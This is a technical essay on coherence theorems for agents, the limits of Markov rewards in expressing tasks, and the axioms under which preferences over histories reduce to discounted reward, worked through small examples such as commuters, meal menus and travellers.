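For any policy, we can draw a graph with a dot for each final state and an arrow from X to Y if there is some state and time from which the policy ends in X although it could have reached Y. The policy is optimal for a valuation u exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every arrow from X to Y.

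By the theorem, the policy is optimal for some non-constant valuation exactly when at least one final state cannot be reached from another by following arrows.

To prove one direction, suppose you can follow arrows from every final state to every other, directly or through intermediate dots. Values can't rise along an arrow, so u(X) ≥ u(Y) and u(Y) ≥ u(X) for every pair of final states X and Y, which means u is constant.

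For the other direction, suppose no chain of arrows leads from X to Y. We can give the value 0 to X and every state that a chain of arrows reaches from X, and 1 to every other state. Y gets 1, so the valuation isn't constant. Any arrow from a state worth 0 leads to a state worth 0, so no arrow goes from a lower value to a higher one, and the policy is optimal.

Wentworth and Lorell put this in terms of "inconsistent revealed preferences". Suppose that two states at the same time both allow a move to A or B, and the policy moves to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have the same V, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. If chains of such equalities link all the final states, the policy can be optimal only for a constant valuation.

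Equalities can also arise without a direct reversal. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a system swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. It never makes opposite choices between the same two foods, yet all three must have equal value. Wentworth and Lorell cover this case, which is a loop of three arrows in the graph, by counting any cycle as an inconsistency.

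### The homebody and the visitor

Suppose the traveller from the last section can ride free between any two of her three cities every day, and her policy is always to stay where she is. From San Francisco she ends in San Francisco, though she could have reached San Jose or Berkeley, so arrows lead from San Francisco to both. The same goes for the other two cities, so only a constant valuation fits. This traveller treats whichever city she is in as the best, unlike in the last section, where a good plan was to stay in the city that was best. A policy of moving every day, always in the same direction round the circuit, also fits only a constant valuation.

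A visitor to a building can reach either of two prize rooms, A and B, from either door. She goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door. The first choice is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, and the second only if B is worth at least as much as A, so her policy is optimal only if the rooms have equal value. If A and B are the only possible final states, the valuation must therefore be constant.

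Now suppose she could also stay out in the street, and never does. Arrows lead from both rooms to the street, and none lead back. A valuation of 1 for either room and 0 for the street makes her policy optimal. Her reversal shows that if she maximises the value of final states, she must be indifferent between the rooms, but she may still care about getting inside. (Her choices could also reflect a preference between the rooms if the state recorded which door she used.)

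### How many policies fail?

The theorem excludes few policies when travel is easy. With three cities and unrestricted travel, there are 27 plans for the last day, because the traveler can end in any of the three cities from each starting point. The theorem excludes only the 6 plans that end in a different city from each starting point. Every other plan never ends in at least one city, so it is optimal for a valuation that gives that city 0 and the rest 1. Earlier days make no difference, because she can still reach every city on the last day. With ten cities, the theorem excludes about one last-day plan in 2,800.

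In any environment, a policy is optimal for some valuation of final states if there is at least one final state it never ends in. For example, a robot that moves around a house according to an arbitrary table of moves, but never finishes in the cellar, is optimal for the goal of finishing anywhere else.

Passing is even easier if the state includes something the agent can't affect. Suppose each state records whether it is a leap year. No arrow connects a leap-year ending to an ordinary one, so a valuation that gives all leap-year endings one value and all ordinary endings a lower one makes every policy optimal. We could avoid this by requiring the valuation to differ between two endings that the agent could have chosen between.

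A stricter treatment of ties excludes many more policies. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* considers a rule under which a policy must choose at random whenever its best options tie. A deterministic policy then can't have any ties, so a single loop of arrows excludes it. For a one-day trip between three cities, the rule allows only 3 of the 27 plans, the ones that end in the same city from every starting point. With ten cities, it allows 10 of 10 billion. But over longer trips, the rule also excludes a sensible traveller who has two equally good routes and always takes the same one.

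Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, replace the yes-or-no test with a score. They allow a reward on every move, so any policy is optimal for some reward function, and ask how easily a policy arises from maximising rewards. A policy's coherence is the probability of getting it by picking rewards at random and then taking a policy that is optimal for them, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random.

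They couldn't calculate this ratio directly, so they trained a classifier to tell which method had produced a policy. If the classifier gives a 0.8 probability that a policy came from rewards, the policy's coherence is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states, four actions and the option to stay put in any state. The most useful clue was how often a policy got stuck in one state. This was less common among policies that came from rewards, so a policy like the homebody's would tend to score low.

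The score depends on which rewards are assumed to be likely, and no choice is obviously right. If we consider only rewards for a single move, most policies are not optimal for any of them in environments where every state can be reached from every other. But when Xu, Ngo and Soto made the results of actions random, policies derived from rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, and their scores hardly differed from those of random policies.

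### When paths never meet

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a kind of environment in which the theorem rules out no policies. If the agent always starts in the same state, and the possible paths branch and never rejoin, there is only one way to reach each final state. Any path the agent takes is therefore the best way to reach the state where it ends.

Let X be the final state that the policy reaches from the start. The graph has an arrow into X from another final state only if there is a point from which the agent could reach X but the policy leads it to that other state. In a tree, every point from which the agent can reach X lies on the single path to X, and the policy follows that path, so there are no arrows into X. Giving X the value 1 and every other final state the value 0 therefore makes the policy optimal at every point.

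A program that writes text one word at a time is in this position if its state is all the text so far. Two different beginnings never become the same text, so any deterministic way of choosing the next word passes the test.

Wentworth agreed that the objection was technically correct, but Byrnes himself didn't think it mattered much in practice. Like Ngo, Byrnes set aside the microscopic traces that the past leaves in the present. In the real world, many different routes lead to the same result, as far as anyone can measure. Wentworth added that the theorem assumes the agent can observe the entire state, and no real agent can observe every molecule.

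The theorem is most informative in environments between these extremes. Different routes must lead the agent to the same choice, or it can't choose inconsistently. Early choices must also make some final states unreachable. Otherwise only the last move matters, as it did for the traveller with free rides.

### When the agent can't see everything

Wentworth and Lorell call their theorem a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty. They say it is easy to add chance to the results of actions, but that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". The best action then depends on what the agent believes, so it can differ between two identical states if the agent has different evidence in each.

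For example, suppose the building has one prize, and the staff usually open the front door when the prize is in room A and the side door when it is in room B. A visitor who knows this but can't see the prize should go to A if the front door is open and to B if the side door is open. The full state includes the prize's location. Suppose the prize is in B. If the front door is open, she goes to A and misses the prize, though she could have gone to B and got it. If the side door is open, she goes to B and gets it, though she could have gone to A and missed it. Arrows therefore run both ways between having the prize and missing it, so no valuation that prefers having it makes her policy optimal from every state, even though she can't do better without more information.

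Real agents also make mistakes, but this is less of a problem for the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell observe that it extends to policies whose value is within some small ε of the best achievable. An arrow from X to Y then means that Y is worth at most ε more than X. For the homebody, no two cities can differ in value by more than ε.

The errors can add up, though. Suppose 10,000 final states form one loop, with an arrow from each to the next and no others. If ε is 0.0001, the values can rise by that much at each step and cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The policy is then never more than 0.0001 short of optimal, but the agent may still care a great deal about where it ends. The extended theorem is therefore most informative when the inconsistencies involve only a few options.

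### Coherence at a distance

The theorem relies on there being no rewards before the end, because anyone free to choose those rewards can make any policy optimal. Wentworth and Lorell take this to show that coherence constrains an agent that makes decisions now for the sake of something far away in time. They compare it to an electric field, which can take any form if charges can be put anywhere, but must obey strict rules in a region without charges.

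One reader asked whether the theorem would still hold if a state halfway through also had value. According to the reply, it extends to occasional rewards as long as there are long stretches without any, and coherence places some constraints on behavior during those stretches.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* concludes that if an incoherent system maximises any utility at all, short-range goals must dominate. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, but "short-range" here includes any reward attached to individual actions. In a comment on the paper, Byrnes gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and also wants to act with honour at all times. In the theorem's terms, Bob's honour is a reward on each action. He may plan carefully for the next twenty years and still fail the test because he turns down a dishonest shortcut. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence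 that an agent doesn't plan ahead.

### Does this make it a coherence theorem?

According to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, such theorems are generally supposed to show that an agent must be following a dominated strategy if no consistent ranking of outcomes fits its behaviour. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows this for expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and several other cited results don't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

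Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even after a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent between the two, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. Thornley calls her inability to rank them a preferential gap, which no utility function can represent.

One critic replied by proving that if an agent has a price for swapping any world for any other, and nobody can pump money from it, then its preferences don't run in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but said that a utility function requires more than the absence of circles.

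Wentworth and Lorell's result doesn't answer Thornley either. They assume that final states have values and ask which policies fit those values, while Thornley asks why an agent should have such values at all. Another reader similarly complained that the hard part of a coherence theorem is getting from preferences to a utility function. Wentworth replied that he starts from utility over distant outcomes because that is what he means by optimising them.

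The egg and the album show what this leaves open. Suppose the woman passes through one of three doors:

- At the first she can have the album or the egg with a dollar, and takes the album.
- At the second she can have the album or the plain egg, and takes the egg.
- At the third she can have the egg with or without the dollar, and takes the dollar too.

The arrows form a loop, so if these are the only endings, her policy is optimal only for a constant valuation, in which the dollar is worth nothing. But she wants the dollar, and she never takes something she likes less than the alternative at any door. The theorem correctly implies that she doesn't maximise a non-constant utility over final states, but it doesn't show that she has lost anything.

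Wentworth and Lorell reply to this kind of objection that coherence is about revealed preferences, which we infer from choices, and that an agent usually has these whatever else is going on in its head. The woman's revealed preferences are circular, but calling this a fault assumes that by taking the album at the first door she ranked it at least as high as the egg with the dollar. Thornley denies that choosing across a preferential gap expresses any ranking.

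## Which tasks can Markov reward not express?

A Markov reward can make any deterministic, memoryless policy optimal. It only has to give the agent 1 for the action the policy picks in the current state and 0 for any other. This is Shah's construction again, except that a memoryless policy needs one reward for each state–action pair, not one for each history. To make the commuter follow the rule "bus from Home, bike from Office", we give her a reward of 1 whenever she takes the bus at Home or cycles at the Office. If the process never ends and γ = 0.9, her total discounted reward is 10 if she follows the rule and less if she ever breaks it.

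For this reason, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider the question trivial if a task is a single such policy. The question is harder when a task accepts several policies or ranks those that fall short of the best. Rankings matter in practice because a learning program rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so its reward must also compare imperfect policies correctly.

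### Discounted visits

To calculate a policy's expected return, we only need to know how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. For a given starting state, the expected discounted visits to a state–action pair are

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Let H and O be the commuter's total discounted visits to Home and the Office under her rule, with γ = ½. She starts at Home. From there she reaches the Office nine times in ten and otherwise stays at Home, and from the Office she always returns Home. So H = 1 + ½(0.1H + O) and O = ½ × 0.9H, which give H ≈ 1.38 and O ≈ 0.62. These are her discounted visits to (Home, bus) and (Office, bike), and she makes none to the other four pairs. For any policy, the discounted visits to all six pairs add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here.

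The policy's value is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all pairs. (If the reward also depends on the next state, r(s, a) is its average over the possible next states.) With the employer's reward of 1 for the Office and 0 for Home, the value is 0.62. Value is therefore linear in visits. If one policy's visits are halfway between those of two others, its value is halfway between theirs, whatever the rewards are.

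It follows that an agent maximising a Markov reward never needs a memory, provided it can see the state. Take any policy, however much it remembers, and record its visits. Then build a memoryless policy that chooses each action in a state with a probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the state. For every policy, the total visits to a state s′ satisfy

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 if s′ is the starting state, otherwise 0) + γ Σ ρ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a).

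Once we fix the shares, these equations have only one solution, so the memoryless policy has the same visits as the original and the same value under every Markov reward. Randomising doesn't help either, because a random choice is, as before, never worth more than the best action it might pick.

The café customer from earlier wants to try both tea and coffee by the end of the week. If she alternates, starting with tea, and γ = 0.9, her discounted visits are 5.26 to tea and 4.74 to coffee. A customer who orders tea with probability 0.526 each day, and coffee otherwise, has the same expected discounted visits. No Markov reward can therefore favour the first customer over the second, although only the first is sure to have both drinks. For the same reason, no Markov reward could make the traveller's single lap strictly best, since the lap requires her to leave San Francisco the first time and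 stay there the second.

### If the reward ignores the action

If the reward depends only on the state, two actions that lead to the same states with the same probabilities always have the same value, just as they do when histories leave out actions. For example, a driver rewarded only for the car's position has no reason to signal before turning, because signalling doesn't change where the car goes.

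Markov reward can also fail to express a task when the actions have different effects. The commuter, for instance, still takes the bus only if she is indifferent between all three of her options. That requires equal rewards for Home and the Office, which makes every other policy optimal too.

A reward on states may also work in one environment and fail in another. Abel and colleagues prove this with an example that we can picture as a building with two rooms and two buttons. The rule is to press the left button in the first room and the right button in the second. In one building, the left button keeps you where you are and the right one moves you to the other room, so if you follow the rule you end up staying in the first room. A reward for being in that room is enough to express the rule. In another building the buttons do the opposite, so the same rule keeps you in the second room, and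 the reward must favour the second room instead. No reward on rooms works in both buildings, but a reward for pressing the correct button in each room does.

### Alice's task and Bob's reward

The paper by Abel and colleagues is about Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who learns to maximise reward. Alice knows Bob's environment, including his discount factor, and has to convey the task through a Markov reward. Her task can take one of three forms:

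- A set of acceptable policies, with all other deterministic, memoryless policies unacceptable.
- An ordering of those policies, which may leave some of them unranked.
- An ordering of histories of a fixed length.

Abel and colleagues compare the policies' values from Bob's starting state for the first two forms, and the histories' returns for the third. Their main theorem is that each form includes at least one task, in some environment, that no Markov reward expresses.

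*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, but the meaning of a whole reward function is the preferences between policies that it produces. The paper informally restates the 2021 theorem as saying that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. This is stronger than the original theorem, and it isn't true. An environment with one state and two actions has only two policies, and a reward can make either one best or make them tie.

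Markov reward can't express a task that favours one plan over another for a room Bob never reaches, because those plans don't affect his return. A more interesting example from Abel and colleagues is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is Bob's position. There are four acceptable policies, one for each direction. Suppose a reward makes "always north" and "always east" optimal from every square. Then north and east are both optimal actions in every square, so zigzagging between them is also optimal, even though it fails the task.

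Skalse and Abate show that a reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal from every state if and only if the set consists of every policy that chooses, in each state, from a fixed list of actions permitted there. So what Bob may do in one square can't depend on what he does in another. If the state also recorded his last direction, a reward for repeating it would be enough to express the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that reward machines provide this kind of memory, which makes the reward Markov again.

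### Fish or pasta

The smallest interesting case has two states and two actions. A cook serves lunch and dinner every day, and each meal is either fish or pasta. The family wants one of each per day but doesn't mind the order. The state records only which meal is next, which doesn't depend on what the cook serves. With lunch listed first, the acceptable policies are fish–pasta and pasta–fish, and the unacceptable ones are fish–fish and pasta–pasta. Abel and colleagues call this the XOR case, after the logical operation "one or the other but not both".

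With γ = 0.9 per meal and lunch first, the discounted visits are 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 to lunch and 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74 to dinner. If L and D are the rewards for each dish at lunch and dinner, the values are:

- V(fish–pasta) = 5.26 L(fish) + 4.74 D(pasta)
- V(pasta–fish) = 5.26 L(pasta) + 4.74 D(fish)
- V(fish–fish) = 5.26 L(fish) + 4.74 D(fish)
- V(pasta–pasta) = 5.26 L(pasta) + 4.74 D(pasta)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

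V(fish–pasta) + V(pasta–fish) = V(fish–fish) + V(pasta–pasta).

Suppose both mixed menus are optimal. The two uniform menus together have the same total value as the two mixed ones, and neither can be better than optimal, so both must be optimal too. The same sum for a single day shows that no reward can rank both mixed days above both uniform ones, so this example proves the theorem for all three forms of task.

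No Markov reward can express the case even if the actions do affect the next state, whatever the discount factor. This follows from another of the paper's proofs, which shows that a Markov reward can place a set of policies above all others only if the set is connected. A set is connected if we can get from any policy in it to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. A policy that isn't optimal can always be improved by changing its action in a single state, and if the original was acceptable, the improved version must be too. Each acceptable policy therefore has a path to an optimal one, and we can get from one optimal policy to another in the same way. Fish–pasta and pasta–fish aren't connected, because they differ at both meals and changing just one of them gives a uniform menu. The four policies of always moving in one direction aren't connected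 either, because they differ in every square.

### Equally good, or just good enough

Now suppose the family accepts anything except pasta twice a day. The acceptable set is connected, since fish–fish is one change away from each mixed menu. But if we want the cook to be indifferent between all three acceptable policies, the equation above gives pasta–pasta the same value too.

We can relax this and require only that every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one. A reward of 1 for fish and 0 for pasta then works, since fish–fish is worth 10, fish–pasta 5.26, pasta–fish 4.74 and pasta–pasta 0. Abel and colleagues call the strict version "equal" realisation and the relaxed one "range" realisation. The relaxed version is easier to achieve, but it doesn't express the family's indifference, so a cook who learns to maximise this reward will serve fish at every meal.

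### Finding the reward, or proving there is none

Abel and colleagues also provide a method for finding a suitable reward. It treats the reward for each state–action pair as an unknown and calculates how often each policy visits each pair. A policy's value is then a sum of the unknowns weighted by those visits, so the requirement that one policy be better than another becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then find a reward that satisfies all the inequalities at once, if one exists.

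A reward of 0 everywhere would make all policies tie, so the program requires acceptable policies to beat unacceptable ones by a margin ε, and it maximizes ε. If ε can't be above 0, no Markov reward expresses the task. For the family that wants one of each dish, the conditions include V(fish–fish) + ε ≤ V(fish–pasta) and V(pasta–pasta) + ε ≤ V(pasta–fish). Adding these and using the equation above gives 2ε ≤ 0.

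The program only has to compare the acceptable policies with their unacceptable neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in the action taken in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can be improved one such change at a time until it is optimal, and it has to pass through one of these neighbours on the way. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies, but each has only eight neighbours.

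The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. But the input includes Alice's list of policies, which can be very long. With twenty states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion policies to sort into acceptable and unacceptable. The method also assumes rewards can be any number. If Alice can use only a few fixed values, the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works.

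To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the program on random sets of acceptable policies. They tested 200 sets for each setting, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. More sets were expressible under range realisation than under equal realisation, and fewer were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Connectedness helps explain this last result. A set of two policies can be expressible only if they differ in exactly one state, which is true of one pair in ten in an environment of this size.

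The experiment shows that Abel and colleagues could find inexpressible tasks without searching for strange exceptions. It doesn't measure how often people want such tasks, since a random set of policies is unlikely to match anything a person would ask for. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

Another test used a reward designed for two very cautious policies on a small grid with a goal and a fire. The agent sometimes slipped sideways. Next to the fire, both policies avoided stepping towards danger and relied on slips to make progress. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of the two policies under the designed reward. It learned a slightly different policy under the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

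### Trade-offs, risk and possibility

Abel and colleagues prove that Markov reward cannot express some tasks. Skalse and Abate ask exactly when it can express three familiar kinds of task. For them, a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all memoryless policies correctly, including randomised ones.

The first kind of task combines several rewards. Suppose a carer visits one of two patients each day, and the patient she visits gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. If she visits the first patient with probability p each day and γ = 0.9, the patients' expected returns are 10p and 10(1 − p). If we rank her policies by the worse-off patient's expected return, the best choice is p = ½, which gives each patient 5. A Markov reward of x for visiting the first patient and y for visiting the second gives an expected return of 10px + 10(1 − p)y. This is highest when she always visits the same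 patient, unless x = y, in which case every p is equally good.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward can express any such combination, a weighted sum of the separate rewards can express it too. The theorem resembles a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the utilities of a group's members. It excludes many natural rules, apart from degenerate cases:

- Maximise the worst of several returns.
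- Satisfy as many minimum requirements as possible.
- Maximise one return after another has reached a minimum.
- Give one return absolute priority and use the next only to break ties.

A courier firm that wants as many deliveries as possible, subject to a limit on expected accidents, has a rule of the third type. A weighted sum can only give each accident a negative weight, so enough extra deliveries will always make up for another accident.

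Skalse and Abate suggest that such rules fail because the best choice may depend on how much of each reward has accumulated so far. But their definition uses only expected returns, and a memoryless policy can always match the expected returns of a policy with memory, as the carer does by tossing a coin. She would need to remember her past visits if we wanted the patients to get similar numbers of visits in each actual history. Their theorem doesn't depend on this explanation.

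The second kind of task involves risk aversion. Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble's expected return is 5.5. Economists often model this by applying a concave function, whose slope decreases, to the amount received. With a square root, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble only 1.66. Could new rewards make the return of every history the square root of its old return?

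It's easy to see the difficulty if there is one state and two actions, work with a reward of 1 and rest with a reward of 0. If the new rewards are x for work and y for rest, then

new return = y/(1 − γ) + (x − y) × old return.

The new return is a straight-line function of the old one, so it can't be a square root. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if γ is at least ½ and two rewards put all conceivable histories in the same order, then each return is a straight-line function of the other. Their proof uses the fact that with γ this high, an agent that chooses between two rewards at each step can produce any return between the lowest and the highest.

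They were unsure whether the theorem needs this condition on γ, but it does need some lower limit. Suppose three actions have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and γ = 0.1. All later rewards together are then worth at most about 0.11 at the current step, so the first action on which two histories differ determines which has the higher return. Changing the middle reward to 0.6 keeps all histories in the same order, but the new return isn't a straight-line function of the old one.

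The words "all conceivable histories" also matter, because most environments don't allow every sequence of moves. If paths branch and never rejoin, as in Byrnes's example, the designer can give each ending its own reward and transform the returns in any way. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not work in a different one.

They call the third kind of task "modal", because it concerns what is possible as well as what happens. For example, someone may want a cleaning robot always to be able to return to its charger, whether or not it does. In a particular house, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising every place the robot can't get back from. But the bottom of a step may be a trap in one house and have a ramp in another, so no single ordinary reward works in every house unless the modal task doesn't really depend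 on what is possible.

This third theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. Its importance depends on how much the designer knows. A designer with a complete map can mark the traps, but people often use reinforcement learning because they don't have one. Skalse and Abate outline an algorithm that would learn how easily the robot can get back and adjust the robot's reward to match, but they haven't tested it.

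### Would a richer objective be enough?

A utility function over whole histories solves some of these problems. It can equal the number of days on which the family had both dishes, or the square root of each history's return. But it doesn't solve the robot's problem, because the same history can occur in a house with a ramp and in a house without one.

Subramani and colleagues make such comparisons systematically. For each of the 289 ordered pairs of their 17 formalisms, they determine whether the first can express every ranking of memoryless policies that the second can, in every environment. They find that applying a function to the return of each history can express as much as an arbitrary utility over histories, because the return can encode the whole history. Suppose the café customer gets 1 for tea and 2 for coffee, with γ = 0.1. If she orders tea, coffee, coffee, tea and so on, her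 return begins 1.221, and its digits record every drink in order. A suitable function can therefore assign any utility to any history, although it may be too irregular for a program to learn.

Some goals are hard for a Markov reward to express because it discounts the future. Suppose a commuter leaves Home with probability p each day and stays at the Office once she gets there. If p is above 0, she is certain to get there eventually. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express the goal "reach the Office at some point". Under this goal, every policy with p above 0 has a value of 1, and never leaving has a value of 0. With a reward of 1 per day at the Office and a discount factor γ of 0.9, leaving at once is worth 9, but leaving with probability 0.001 each day is worth only about 0.09. No other Markov reward can reproduce the goal's ranking either, because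 the value of a policy changes continuously with p. If every policy with p above 0 has the same value, never leaving must have that value too.

Each history either satisfies a temporal logic sentence or doesn't, so temporal logic can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in an environment without chance. Maximising the long-run average reward, another of the 17 formalisms, can express the commuter's goal, but differences that last for only a finite time don't affect the average.

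Even utility over histories cannot express some simple goals. Suppose an airline chooses how often to use a reliable plane, and wants at least a 95 per cent chance that a flight is on time, with no credit for doing better. If being on time has a higher utility than being late, a 99 per cent chance has a higher expected utility than a 95 per cent chance. If being on time and being late have equal utility, a 50 per cent chance is as good as a 95 per cent chance.

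| Task | Can a Markov reward express it? | Can a utility over histories express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one deterministic, memoryless policy | Yes | Yes |
| Serve fish once and pasta once each day | No, if the state records only the next meal | Yes |
| Maximise the expected square root of the return | No, if γ ≥ ½ and every history is possible | Yes |
| Reach the Office eventually, however late | No, unless the state or discounting changes | Yes |
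| Have at least a 95 per cent chance of being on time | No | No |
| Always be able to return to the charger | Only in a known environment | Only in a known environment |

Subramani and colleagues found no formalism both most expressive and easy to optimise, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. They also ask whether some of the goals that Markov rewards can't express are unreasonable. The airline's goal, for example, violates the expected-utility axioms, because the airline is indifferent between 95 and 99 per cent but not between 50 and 95. The family's menu doesn't violate them, so ruling it out as unreasonable requires a further condition on preferences.

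## What must preferences over histories satisfy to reduce to Markov reward?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives, its reward. The family that wants one fish meal and one pasta meal a day looks like a counterexample, since no Markov reward expresses its preferences when the state records only the next meal.

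Rewards can represent the family's preferences if each reward may depend on the whole history. Preferences that satisfy the expected-utility axioms, as the family's do, have a utility function u over histories, and we can set u to 0 for the empty history. If the reward for each step is the change it makes to u, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The family's cook would get 0 at lunch, and 1 at dinner if dinner differed from lunch. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out that allowing such rewards makes the hypothesis trivially true, but that computing them can take a complete memory of the past. For a Markov reward to be enough, preferences must satisfy more than the expected-utility axioms.

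### A reward and a multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add a fifth axiom to the usual four and call it memorylessness. Let τ be a history that ends in some state, let L and M be two lotteries over what happens from that state on, and let τ·L be τ followed by L. Then

τ·L is at least as good as τ·M if and only if L is at least as good as M.

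An agent with such preferences can compare possible futures without knowing how it reached the present state.

The axiom gives utility a simple form. Take a single step t, such as cycling from Home to the Office. We can value a continuation L by its own utility, u(L), or by the utility of the whole, u(t·L). Both are expected utilities, because putting t in front of a lottery just puts it in front of every history in the lottery. By memorylessness, both rank all continuations in the same order. But the expected-utility theorem says that a utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so each must be a rising straight-line function of the other:

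u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t) × u(L), with m(t) > 0.

If nothing follows, u(L) is 0, so r(t) is the utility of the step on its own. For three steps, the rule gives r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃. Each step has a reward and a multiplier that applies to everything after it. A constant multiplier γ gives the discounted return. Because the multipliers are positive, the best continuation from a state never depends on what came before.

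The proof needs lotteries. If memorylessness covered only continuations that are certain, u(t·L) could be any increasing function of u(L), straight or not.

In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axioms for discounted utility over time, according to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019). One of his conditions, stationarity, resembles memorylessness because changing the shared beginning of two streams of outcomes doesn't affect which is better.

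*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reaches the same recursion from a different axiom, "temporal γ-indifference". Each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, and for any lotteries A and B the agent is indifferent between these two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

If we write out the expected utilities and multiply by 1 + γ(t), this becomes

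u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

So putting t first scales every difference between continuations by the same factor. If B is empty, we get the recursion again, with γ(t) as the multiplier. The paper also proves the converse, so preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward with a discount that may vary from step to step.

We can use the recursion to measure the reward and the discount factor. If one walk is worth 10 and two walks in a row are worth 19, a walk has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9.

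The paper claims that its axiom is equivalent to memorylessness once γ(t) can be any nonnegative number, but the proof works only when γ(t) is positive. If γ(t) is 0, nothing after t matters, whereas memorylessness requires the better continuation to remain better.

### Preferences that break memorylessness

Suppose the family values a day with both dishes at 1 and any other day at 0. After a fish lunch, a pasta dinner is better than a fish dinner by 1. After a pasta lunch, a pasta dinner is worse by 1. If D is the utility of a pasta dinner minus that of a fish dinner, the recursion requires m(fish) × D = 1 and m(pasta) × D = −1. Since both multipliers are positive, D would have to be both positive and negative.

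Caring about the worst moment breaks the axiom less obviously. Suppose a hiker scores each day from 1 to 9 and judges a trip by its lowest score. For the last day, she can choose a certain 3 or an even chance of 1 or 9. On a one-day trip, the gamble is better because its expected score is 5. But if the day before was a 2, the certain option makes the trip worth 2, while the gamble makes it worth 1 or 2, an average of 1.5. An earlier bad day can therefore reverse her preferences when chance is involved, whereas without chance it could only turn them into ties.

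A third example is a person whose utility is the square root of her total winnings. With no winnings yet, she prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. If she has already won 100, the certain 5 gives her √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble gives an average of √111 and √100, about 10.27, so she prefers the gamble. People often take more risks when they have more to fall back on, but a memoryless preference can't represent this pattern unless the state records the winnings.

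### When rewards simply add up

To get a plain sum of rewards, every multiplier must be 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive this from a stronger axiom, additivity. Write pX + (1 − p)Y for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be any two histories that end in the state where L and M begin. Then for any lotteries N and K,

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N is at least as good as p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

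if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁.

They admit that this is hard to interpret, and show that memorylessness plus a simpler condition gives the same result. Take two possible beginnings and two possible endings, where either ending can follow either beginning. If a fair coin decides between the two resulting histories, the agent must not care which beginning goes with which ending. Now let one beginning be the step t and the other empty, and one ending be L and the other empty. A coin toss between t·L and the empty history must then be as good as a coin toss between t alone and L alone. So r(t) + m(t)u(L) = r(t) + u(L), and m(t) = 1 whenever u(L) isn't 0.

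This rules out discounting as a preference in its own right, but a designer can reproduce its effect by giving the process a chance of ending after each step. If the process continues with probability 0.9, the expected sum weights later rewards exactly as a discount factor of γ = 0.9 would.

A preference for saving the best until last violates additivity but not memorylessness. Suppose a plain meal is worth 1, a feast is worth 3, and each meal multiplies the value of what follows by 1.2. Ending with the feast is worth 1 + 1.2 × 3 = 4.6, and starting with it is worth 3 + 1.2 × 1 = 4.2. In a plain sum, both orders are worth 4. Temporal γ-indifference also excludes this preference, because it doesn't allow a multiplier above 1.

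Another example is a couple who take two holidays a year and mainly want at least one of them to be good. If a good holiday has a reward of 0.9 and a multiplier of 0.1, and a bad one has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, then two good holidays are worth 0.99, one is worth 0.9 whether it comes first or second, and none is worth 0. The couple much prefer a coin toss over which holiday is good (0.9) to a coin toss between two good holidays and two bad ones (0.495). Under additivity, they would have to be indifferent.

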